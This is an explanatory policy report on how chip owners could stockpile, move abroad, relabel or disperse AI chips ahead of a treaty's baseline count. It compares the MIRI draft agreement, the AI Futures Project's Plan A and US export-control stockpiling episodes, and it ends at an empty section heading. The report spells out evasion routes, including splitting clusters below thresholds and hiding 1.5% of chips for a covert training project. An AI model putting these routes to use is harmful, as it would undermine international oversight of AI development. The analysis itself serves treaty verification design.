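# Hiding and moving AI chips before a treaty counts them

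## What a baseline declaration is and why chips might move before it

A baseline declaration is the first official statement of what a party to an international agreement holds. AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. In an agreement on these chips, each country would declare the type, number and location of those it held on a set day, called the baseline date. Limits, quotas and inspections would all start from that list, so an error in it would carry through every later figure until somebody found it.

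Governments rarely negotiate in secret from start to finish, so chip owners will probably learn that a count is coming before it binds them. Before then, they can buy more chips, send chips abroad, describe them as something else, or split them into lots too small to count. No agreement of this kind exists yet, so evidence of how chip owners would respond has to come from draft agreements, the chip trade under US export controls, and weapons and environmental treaties that began with a count of their own.

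### Why an agreement would count chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for monitoring computing power because it depends on physical chips, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and send anywhere. A large model needs many chips in one place or in a few. According to the brief, the computing power used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and the data centres that supply it are large enough to detect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so only a few organisations hold the records of where chips were made. The brief says a verification system could track, among other things, the total number of AI chips in use.

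A chip count measures how much a country could compute, not what it actually computes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, which means ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. The baseline declaration matters most for the second job. A monitor can attach a measuring device to a chip only after learning where the chip is.

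Chips differ greatly in speed, so a bare number of them would mislead. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a data-centre model from 2022) that would match a given computing capacity. In its simplest form the conversion is a weighted sum:

H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of a type × speed of that type ÷ speed of an H100)

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, and the older A100 at 312 trillion. A thousand A100s therefore come to about 315 H100-equivalents. The measure is crude because it ignores memory. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100, even though its larger and faster memory lets it run many models faster. Negotiators would have to write the conversion into the treaty, because a different measure would change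 how much each side appeared to hold. They would also need to set a lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lets groups of chips below 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities.

### The sequence of dates

Seven moments matter: the first rumours, the announcement of talks, signature, entry into force (the day the signed agreement becomes legally binding), the baseline date, the declaration itself and the first inspection. The opportunities to hide or move chips differ from one interval to the next. The table assumes that the baseline date comes after entry into force.

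| Gap | What a chip owner knows | Room to act |
|---|---|---|
| First rumours to announced talks | A count is possible, terms unknown | Any purchase or move that ordinary law allows, at the owner's own risk, since talks may never open |
| Announced talks to signature | A count is likely, perhaps with draft limits | The same moves, with more reason to make them and often the most time |
| Signature to entry into force | The exact text | The same moves, fitted to the final definitions and thresholds |
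| Entry into force to baseline date | The exact text, now binding | Chips can still change hands or places before the count, unless the agreement freezes transfers |
| Baseline date to declaration | Which holdings it must report | Moving a chip no longer removes the duty to report it; only a false or incomplete statement does the hiding |
| Declaration to first inspection | What the declaration contains | Time to make sites and records agree with the statement |

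Negotiators can set the baseline date before the agreement takes effect. Suppose governments announce talks on 1 March, sign on 1 September and bring the agreement into force on 1 January. If the baseline date is also 1 January, owners have ten months after the announcement to rearrange their holdings before anybody counts them. If the text instead sets a look-back date, such as 1 February, a month before the announcement, owners can still rearrange their holdings, but they must account for every sale, transfer and disposal since that date. The declaration is due after the agreement takes effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows 120 days for a register of chip clusters, which in this example would be due on 1 May. The same draft cites as a precedent the Washington naval treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied inventories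 of their capital ships and tonnage.

Inspection belongs to a wider class of cross-checks, tests of a declaration against records or physical evidence that the declaring party did not prepare for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two sources for such tests. Under a chain-of-custody rule, firms would document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, and inspectors at chip factories would audit inventories and look for unauthorised production. Records like these allow a simple sum, the chip balance:

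chips acquired − chips transferred out − chips destroyed − chips declared = unexplained chips

A country that acquired 50,000 chips, sold 6,000, scrapped 1,000 and declared 40,000 has 3,000 left to explain. These may be a hidden stock, meaning chips the country should have declared but did not, or the gap may equally be the result of bad bookkeeping.

### Four moves, and when each breaks a rule

Stockpiling means acquiring extra chips before the count. A cloud company might bring forward two years of orders because it expects the agreement to cap later purchases.

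If a company moves chips abroad, another government, or none, will have to declare them. The company might, for example, ship half its chips from a country that plans to join the agreement to a data centre in one that does not. A developer can get much the same effect without shipping anything, by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can use this to escape checks that depend on tracing hardware.

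Relabelling changes how chips are described without moving or altering them. For example, an owner might list a working cluster as scrap, or name a subsidiary in an exempt industry as its user.

Dispersal spreads chips across many sites so that each site holds fewer than a party must declare. A firm might break up a cluster of 1,000 chips and spread them over dozens of offices. How practical this is depends heavily on the threshold. To keep 10,000 H100s below a threshold of 16 per site, an owner would need at least 667 sites, but with a threshold of 1,000, 11 would be enough. Hundreds of sites mean hundreds of leases and many employees who know something about the dispersal. Scattered chips are also less useful for training a large model, which works best over very fast links between neighbouring machines.

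Before an agreement binds anyone, stockpiling and dispersing chips are ordinary business decisions, and so is relocating them in most cases. Firms buy early when prices are rising, and they move equipment towards cheap electricity or new customers. The main exception is export law. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and anyone who ships a covered chip there without a licence breaks that law, with or without a treaty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The legality of relabelling depends on whether the new description is true. An owner may retire old chips and record them as surplus, but filing a false customs form is already an offence.

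Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government would arguably breach that duty if it sent most of its chips out of reach of the count, but probably not if it bought more chips before a cap. The article applies to states, so companies are not bound until national law binds them.

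A chip's legal status can change when the declaration falls due, even if the chip never moves. A crate of processors in a warehouse is lawful property the day before the deadline, but becomes hidden stock the day after if the owner's country leaves it off the list. Conversely, chips that crossed a border during the notice period are not hidden if the receiving country declares them.

### Hiding chips and inflating the count

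Whether an owner wants to declare a low or high number of chips depends on how the agreement uses that number. Owners hide chips when an agreement will limit, monitor or destroy the ones they declare. For example, if each party must give up 30% of the chips it declares, an owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents that declares them all keeps 70,000. If it declares only 80,000, it gives up 24,000 and keeps 76,000, including 20,000 that escape all monitoring.

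If the agreement permanently caps each party at 80% of its baseline, a holder that honestly declares 100,000 chips may keep 80,000. If it claims 125,000 instead, its cap is 100,000 and it loses nothing. This gives holders a reason to inflate their declarations, for example by counting broken chips as working or listing chips that belong to someone else. An agreement that monitors declared chips now and also bases later quotas on them would give holders reasons both to underdeclare and to overdeclare.

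Overstating the number of chips is easier to catch than leaving some out. Inspectors can test an inflated claim by visiting the declared site and asking to see the chips. Omitted chips have no declared address, so to confirm that the list is complete, inspectors have to show that there are no undeclared chips anywhere in the country.

Stockpiling can serve both aims. A country that buys chips before the baseline date can raise its quota by declaring them truthfully, and an inspection would find nothing wrong. Or it could leave them out of the declaration and add them to a hidden stock. A verifier who sees a surge in orders before a count can therefore infer little about motive until the declaration shows whether the new chips are included.

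States and firms also want different things. A government thinks first about its rivals. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a hypothetical US–China agreement under which each side would declare its large training runs and a joint secretariat would compare the reports with chip inventories. Daley argues that both sides gain from this warning of each other's large runs if neither expects a small lead to last. The side in front has little reason to take part if a large enough lead could become permanent. Distrust can lead governments to hide chips even when both want the agreement to work. Baker and colleagues point out that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, and a reserve of undeclared chips offers some protection against that.

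A firm's reasons are mostly commercial. It has paid for the chips, they lose value quickly, and it does not want competitors or foreign inspectors to learn what it runs on them. Idle chips earn nothing, so a firm that hides some will be tempted to keep using them, which draws power and involves staff and customers. A state, however, can leave a reserve switched off. Firms would not normally be parties to the agreement either. In Daley's example, national law binds the laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters, so a firm that conceals chips deceives its own government first, unless that government is helping. Incentives within a country may also conflict. If a government divides a national quota according to what each firm reports, firms have reason to inflate their figures while the government would like the total to look small, so the national declaration could contain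 errors in both directions.

### Where the diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement in force requires countries to declare their AI chips. The most prominent recent call for a global arrangement on AI came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres on 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He urged member states to develop a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation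 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The phrase seems to mean shared minimum standards for AI systems, not a count of chips. Participants in Barbados discussed chips as something to share, and proposed regional pools of processors for countries that lack them.

Published accounts of the AI talks between the United States and China mention no plan to count chips. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that month, the two governments set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use for AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not drift toward global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and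 China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The plan for the November round in Shenzhen was to share testing methods and create the alert channel (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

After that meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He mentioned chips only as goods that Washington restricts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the US Commerce Department had tightened those restrictions the same week, including for overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

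Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to check commitments on AI and concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides still need research, testing and contact with public authorities. The current situation is therefore at most in the first gap between the dates listed above. Chip owners can already read proposed thresholds and deadlines, but only in drafts that no government has adopted.

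## Two proposed US–China agreements and their deadlines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, published one such draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt work towards artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every mental task) until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, each with a veto. A permanent staff called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep records.

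The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), and US and Chinese inspectors must approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is low by present standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make these limits enforceable, the draft requires governments to search for existing chips rather than rely on owners to report them. MIRI expects that if reporting were voluntary, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

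### Article V step by step

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either arithmetic speed or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Ten H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, exceed that limit even though they count as only ten H100s by speed. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or the machines work on a job together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore make a covered cluster. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

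Once the agreement enters into force, each party has 120 days to locate every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a facility that the party has declared to the Technical Body, and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where they exist, and the connections between the chips. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

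Inspectors from other parties monitor this by visiting sites, comparing inventories with documents, and traveling with the national authorities when chips move. The Technical Body may ask for chain-of-custody records. Declared sites must be reachable, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. A party may not spread its clusters over more declared sites than can be monitored, and if it does, the Technical Body can order it to merge some.

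After the first register, each party sends an updated one at least every 90 days. If the first register arrives on 1 May, as in the earlier example, the next is due by 30 July. A party that plans to transfer AI chips, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors may observe the move. In an emergency, the party can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.

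Several of the remaining rules address dispersal and relabelling. Parties may not break up, conceal or reassign chips so that a cluster drops below the threshold. Smaller lots may stay outside declared facilities, but owners may not network them into a cluster or rotate them among sites to evade monitoring. Broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so an owner can't lower its count by listing a working cluster as scrap. Nobody may destroy chips without supervision or resell parts from them without permission. A verifier drawing up a chip balance should therefore find a certificate for every chip listed as destroyed and an approval for nearly every chip listed as transferred.

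If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can lower the threshold immediately for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that requires the Executive Council's agreement. MIRI mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower figure. If an owner had split a cluster into lots of 15, every lot would then exceed the threshold.

### What the draft leaves open before it binds

None of these duties begins before its agreement enters into force. The table lists each rule alongside what an owner can do before it applies, subject to ordinary law and export controls.

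| Rule | When it begins | What an owner can do before then |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting or concealing of clusters | Entry into force | Spread a cluster over small sites |
| Notice and approval for transfers | Entry into force | Sell or ship chips without telling any international body |
| No chip sales to non-parties without authorisation | Entry into force | Send chips to a country that intends to stay outside |
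| Supervised destruction only | Entry into force | Scrap chips without a certificate |
| Tracking of newly made chips | Entry into force | Buy as many chips as suppliers will sell |
| Register of clusters | Up to 120 days after entry into force | Report nothing |

Articles I to VII, which contain the rules on chips and training, set no look-back date and no interim freeze on purchases or transfers. The ban on splitting might still apply to earlier acts, because it covers any step that stops a set of chips from counting as a covered cluster when it "would have been classified" as one. A lawyer could argue that this includes breaking up a cluster a week before the agreement took effect. But under the general rule in Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a party in respect of acts before it entered into force, unless the treaty shows a different intention.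 Negotiators who wanted to cover such splits would have to write a date into the text.

Article V sets no fixed baseline date either, only a deadline for the register, so two countries could report on their clusters as they stood on dates months apart. From the first day, the transfer rule requires owners to get approval before moving chips, but the register may not arrive until day 120. Until then, inspectors who find a shipment of chips have no list to compare it with.

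The register covers only what a party holds, so the history of what it bought, sold or scrapped in earlier years would have to come from outside records. According to the MIRI draft, governments can require reports from owners, study chip distributors' sales and financial records, interview technicians who build data centres, and bring in the police where they suspect smuggling or concealment. The distributors' records are probably the most useful for the months before entry into force, because a buyer who wants to hide a purchase cannot alter the seller's copy.

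The draft is also optimistic about small lots. Parties must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, but owners of a few chips do not have to register them. MIRI justifies this partly by saying it expects few H100-class chips to remain unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. That is plausible while most advanced chips are in data centres, but less plausible if owners have had ten months' warning and the threshold of 16 has been published.

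The draft relies on wide membership to deal with chips sent abroad. Parties would press almost every country to join and would refuse to sell chips to those that did not. A cluster shipped to a non-party during the notice period would escape the register, but if a non-party worked towards superintelligence, the parties could move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix describes a gradual route that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and builds up to the full agreement. Owners would then have much longer to prepare for the count, but inspectors could compare the later register with any figures that governments exchanged in the early stages.

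### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

A search will deter hiding only if it has a fair chance of finding unreported clusters. The MIRI draft gives a rough estimate of that chance for each size of site. The last column of the table adds how long a site of that size would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit if each H100 runs at 40% of its rated 989 trillion operations per second.

| Size of site (H100s) | MIRI's view of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
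|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably feasible | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 10 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 5 years |

MIRI assumes faster computing, with less precise 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, so 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Under either assumption, the threshold of 16 chips suits the training limit fairly well. Someone who keeps the permitted number of chips can pass the 10²² line in a week or a few weeks, but would need years of uninterrupted computing to reach 10²⁴.

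The hardest sites to deal with are in the middle of the table. A site of 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in about a month, or in 12 days on MIRI's faster assumption, and MIRI is unsure whether anyone could find it. The largest data centres are easy to spot because of their size and power demand, and many of them appear in the press. Intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 chips. Below that, the search falls mainly to national authorities, which can demand records and enter buildings. This should work when a company hides chips from its own government, but much less well when the government is hiding them, and MIRI accepts that a country might deliberately undermine its own search. The other parties would then depend on their intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another party finds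 suspicious.

These estimates are expert judgements based on power use and physical size rather than a trial search, and they will probably become too optimistic as chips improve. The table measures computing capacity, but satellites and electricity meters detect buildings and power use. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.3 times the computing capacity of an H100 and draws about 1,000 watts instead of 700. A site matching the capacity of 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 4,400 B200s, and the chips alone would draw 4.4 megawatts instead of 7.

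MIRI considers staggering the deadlines to match what inspectors can find. Governments would declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30, and smaller sites later. The parties would be monitoring the most dangerous sites within days, and intelligence services could build up their search capacity gradually. MIRI compares this with the 1963 test ban treaty, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

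MIRI acknowledges that staggering the deadlines would give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Suppose a government has 50 sites with 5,000 chips each. It knows on the first day that nobody will ask about these 250,000 chips for at least 40 days, and it can watch how inspectors treat the largest sites before it decides what to report. Part of this problem arises because the baseline date moves with the deadline. If negotiators fixed one baseline date for sites of every size and staggered only the reporting deadlines, the government would still have to account for what each small site held on the first day.

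### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

*AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, assumes that some chips will stay hidden and examines how long an agreement can survive that. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence and the result is either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is also a scenario, but it describes what the group thinks governments should do. The deal is a recommendation, while its consequences are meant as predictions. In the 9 July launch post, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this scenario and would have arrived in 2030 without action by the US and Chinese governments.

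The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Under it, companies in many countries continue to train more capable models, whereas MIRI's draft freezes training at a fixed level. The companies publish their research and work in monitored data centres, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but is not listed as a co-author. In the plan he describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put new and existing chips into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Alexander thinks new supply is easy to control because so few companies design or make AI chips. Controlling it would also limit stockpiling if the controls began before the count.

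Alexander calls existing chips "only slightly harder". Most of them are in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and auditors can trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports an AI Futures Project estimate, from a supplement on covert projects, that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Once both governments were confident that they had found almost all of the chips, they would move them into licensed sites. Alexander gives no number of days for any of these steps, but he expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to develop.

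A figure of 98.5% is high compared with what outsiders know today. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing capacity, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The range for smuggled chips alone spans about 1.3 million, while the remaining 1.5% of 2 million is only 30,000. Customer records are weakest for smuggled chips because the invoice does not name the final owner.

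The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because Epoch AI had to work from outside, whereas auditors under a deal could enter buildings and read serial numbers. Chips smuggled before 2026 would also be only a small share of the total by 2029. But the auditors would get much of their access from the government whose declaration they were checking, and the estimate matters most when that government withholds something.

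### What 30,000 hidden chips could train

The total of 2 million H100-equivalents also serves for working out what such a remainder could do. If a search finds 98.5% of them, 30,000 are left. The time they need for a training run is

time = training computation ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, here 40%. The hidden stock then performs

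30,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.19 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

and reaches MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 84,000 seconds, or 23 hours. A model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would take about four days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take 98 days.

That last figure is shorter than the 120 days MIRI's draft allows for the register. The ban on large training runs would apply from the first day, but an owner who meant to break it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before the first list of clusters was due, even if it later declared all the chips it used.

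The calculation assumes that all 30,000 chips are at one site with fast connections, which makes them easier to find. Such a site is three times the size of the smallest one MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably locate, and its chips alone would draw 21 megawatts. If the owner split the chips among 30 sites of 1,000, it would be unclear whether each site could be detected, but each would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own. Groups of 16 would require 1,875 sites. Separate sites can still train one model together, but more slowly. MIRI's definition counts sites working on the same job as a single cluster, and MIRI included the memory limit specifically to make training across scattered sites harder.

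The result also depends on the training methods. The MIRI draft cites research according to which the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the owner of the hidden stock could match the result of today's 98-day run in less than four days. Single advances can also bring large savings. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A saving of that size would by itself cut 98 days to 14. A hidden stock of fixed size therefore becomes more dangerous as methods improve, which is a main reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

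### The covert project in Plan A and its critics

Plan A starts from a much larger stock, about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the beginning of 2029 in its scenario. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 of them. At the same 40% utilisation, that project would pass MIRI's limit in an hour and a half and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. Even so, Alexander reports the group's calculation that a Chinese military project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) and gain a decisive advantage. The same reasoning would apply to a hidden American project.

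The two proposals differ on what makes hidden chips dangerous. MIRI looks at the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because it wants to rule out any model above a certain size. The AI Futures Project looks at the covert project's share of total computing power. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go into AI research and development, so the open projects together have some 200 times as much capacity as the covert one. If computing power is the main driver of progress, the covert project falls far behind and stays behind. Alexander therefore treats the missing 1.5% as a time limit, arguing that governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two, before a hidden project could catch up or the agreement collapses for other reasons.

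The outcome then depends on whether a small project can make up for its lack of chips with better methods. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that limits on giant data centres may not be enough, because researchers who continue to publish might find a learning algorithm that gives superhuman ability on modest hardware. Even a tiny hidden stock of chips would then be enough. This reader wants security clearances for advanced AI researchers, criminal penalties for spreading their results, and American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories.

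In reply, one defender of the plan estimated that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which a covert project lacks. Another pointed out that Plan A tries to slow such progress. In the scenario, gains come mostly from adding chips, because the owner of a hidden cluster can copy a better method but not a data centre. When a reader raised the possibility of a brain-like design that needs far less computing power, defenders answered that such leaps have been rare at a scale far below the frontier. All these replies rest on past trends, and a single exception would undo them.

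The strongest reply was that secrecy alone would not stop either government from cheating. If American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories and keep the results from the public, both governments will know of any very efficient algorithm that is discovered, and either could run it on hidden chips without the other noticing. The deal would hold only if each government was too frightened of the technology to use it. The objector still preferred secrecy because it gains time, but put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only the two governments had such an algorithm. One of the scenario's authors was open to the stricter approach if governments would support it, and said that Plan S, an alternative in the same document with a much longer halt, might be better than Plan A.

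Another reader asked what the pause would achieve if a covert project spent the whole time catching up. The answer was that the project could also be found after the initial count. The authors expect reliable lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing private data to exist by 2040, and these would show with high confidence that there is no covert project. Even without these tools, the authors think a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be detected, though they are less sure of this. The plan therefore relies partly on technology that does not exist yet to make up for an incomplete first declaration.

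In *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) calls for further work on whether the plan is feasible. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they describe the published model as their current best guess. They think more research could improve it significantly and find further ways to prevent, deter or detect covert projects.

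## Buying ahead of US export controls on chips

Both proposals leave owners free to buy chips until the agreement takes effect. The best evidence of how they might use that time comes from China. Since 2022, Chinese firms have faced four major US export rules on AI chips or their memory. The firms' advance warning ranged from almost none to more than six months, so the episodes form a rough natural experiment.

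| Rule | First public sign | When it bound sellers | What Chinese buyers obtained in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Late August 2022 | At once for Nvidia; general rule on 7 October 2022 | No time for a last-minute surge |
| Limits on the A800 and H800 | June 2023 | 23 October 2023 | An unknown part of Nvidia's $9 billion in China sales that year |
| Limits on high-bandwidth memory | 11 June 2024 | 31 December 2024 | About 13 million memory stacks in 2024, by one estimate |
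| Licence requirement for the H20 | Early 2025 | 9 April 2025 | At most $4.6 billion of the $16 billion they ordered |

### The 2022 and 2023 rules

In late August 2022, the US government sent Nvidia a letter that immediately stopped sales of the A100 and H100 to China, so customers had no time to place last orders. The October 2022 rule set limits on a chip's computing power and on the speed of its links to other chips. Firms kept the chips they had already bought. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, parent of the AI company DeepSeek, owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. High-Flyer had grown from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, so its purchases look more like ordinary expansion than stockpiling.

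To keep selling to China, Nvidia soon reduced the link speed of A100s by blowing tiny fuses on the finished chips, and sold them as the A800. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly limited version of the H100. US officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017. CSIS reports that the officials saw their mistake by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to correct it. Over roughly that year, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales in China, including chips of little use for AI.

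Press reports in June 2023 warned that the A800 might be restricted next. The new rule came out in mid-October and gave exporters about a month before it took effect, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to stop shipping the H800 immediately, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. By then the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months. The government could easily cancel the notice period because one company made the chips.

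Buyers of chipmaking equipment had more time, because allied governments often follow US controls months later or not at all. Dutch limits on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, began only in mid-2023. By then, according to CSIS's industry sources, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had bought enough machines to produce 85,000 advanced wafers a month. But it made only about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, the kind it uses for AI chips, because it lacked American tools for other steps.

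Some firms also stockpile ahead of restrictions that are never imposed. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, report that the Chinese memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which did not happen.

### The leaked memory rule

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in large quantities. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relied on Samsung's HBM for its Ascend processors.

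Buyers learned of the coming US limits on AI memory chips in stages. On 12 June 2024, *US mulls gate-all-around, HBM export curbs* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that Washington was considering them. On 31 July, *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024) gave late August as the likely date. A week later, a Reuters story in Dawn, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), said Huawei, Baidu and several startups were already stockpiling, with purchases rising since early in the year.

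The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, later than the press had predicted, but gave sellers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until 31 December to comply. IFP says the plan leaked in June, nearly six months before the rule took effect, while CSIS dates the leak to August. Buyers had 203 days between the first report in June and the 31 December deadline.

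According to IFP, Huawei used the time to store about a year's supply. IFP cites CSIS, whose unnamed industry sources said the stock would cover at least a year of Huawei's planned production. Patel and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, later estimated that China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

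If Samsung had shipped the other 4.4 million stacks evenly from January to November, its December rate would have been about 18 times as high. No memory factory can raise output that quickly, so most of the December stacks must already have been in storage or in production. The rumours probably led Samsung and its customers to prepare, and the published deadline then set the date by which the stacks had to ship.

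Samsung refused to confirm anything about its customers, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025), and its overall export figures are too broad to show whether there was a stockpile. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) reports that Samsung's exports to China rose 53.9%, or roughly $16.6 billion, and attributes the rise to Chinese consumer subsidies and a recovering memory market. At $15 per gigabyte, Epoch AI's assumed price for smuggled memory, 11.4 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would cost about $2.7 billion. That is a sixth of the increase, and the export total also includes phones and televisions, so the rise would be large with or without a stockpile.

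### How long the stored memory lasted

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. A 2026 analysis of Huawei's production by Epoch AI suggests that it lasted longer. The analysis assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of chips survive packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei used the memory in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight:

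received: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

left: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its HBM stockpile during 2026, so by December it has probably run out or nearly run out. Smuggled memory may have made the stockpile last slightly longer. Huawei has also reduced its need for HBM, because half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 use slower memory, which Chinese factories can supply in volume.

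This calculation is a chip balance for a component, and its final result depends heavily on the share of stacks that Huawei received. If Huawei received 70%, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips, and at 90% it would be enough for 410,000. Epoch AI also starts from the same 13 million stacks as Patel and colleagues, so its result does not independently confirm their estimate.

### The H20 orders

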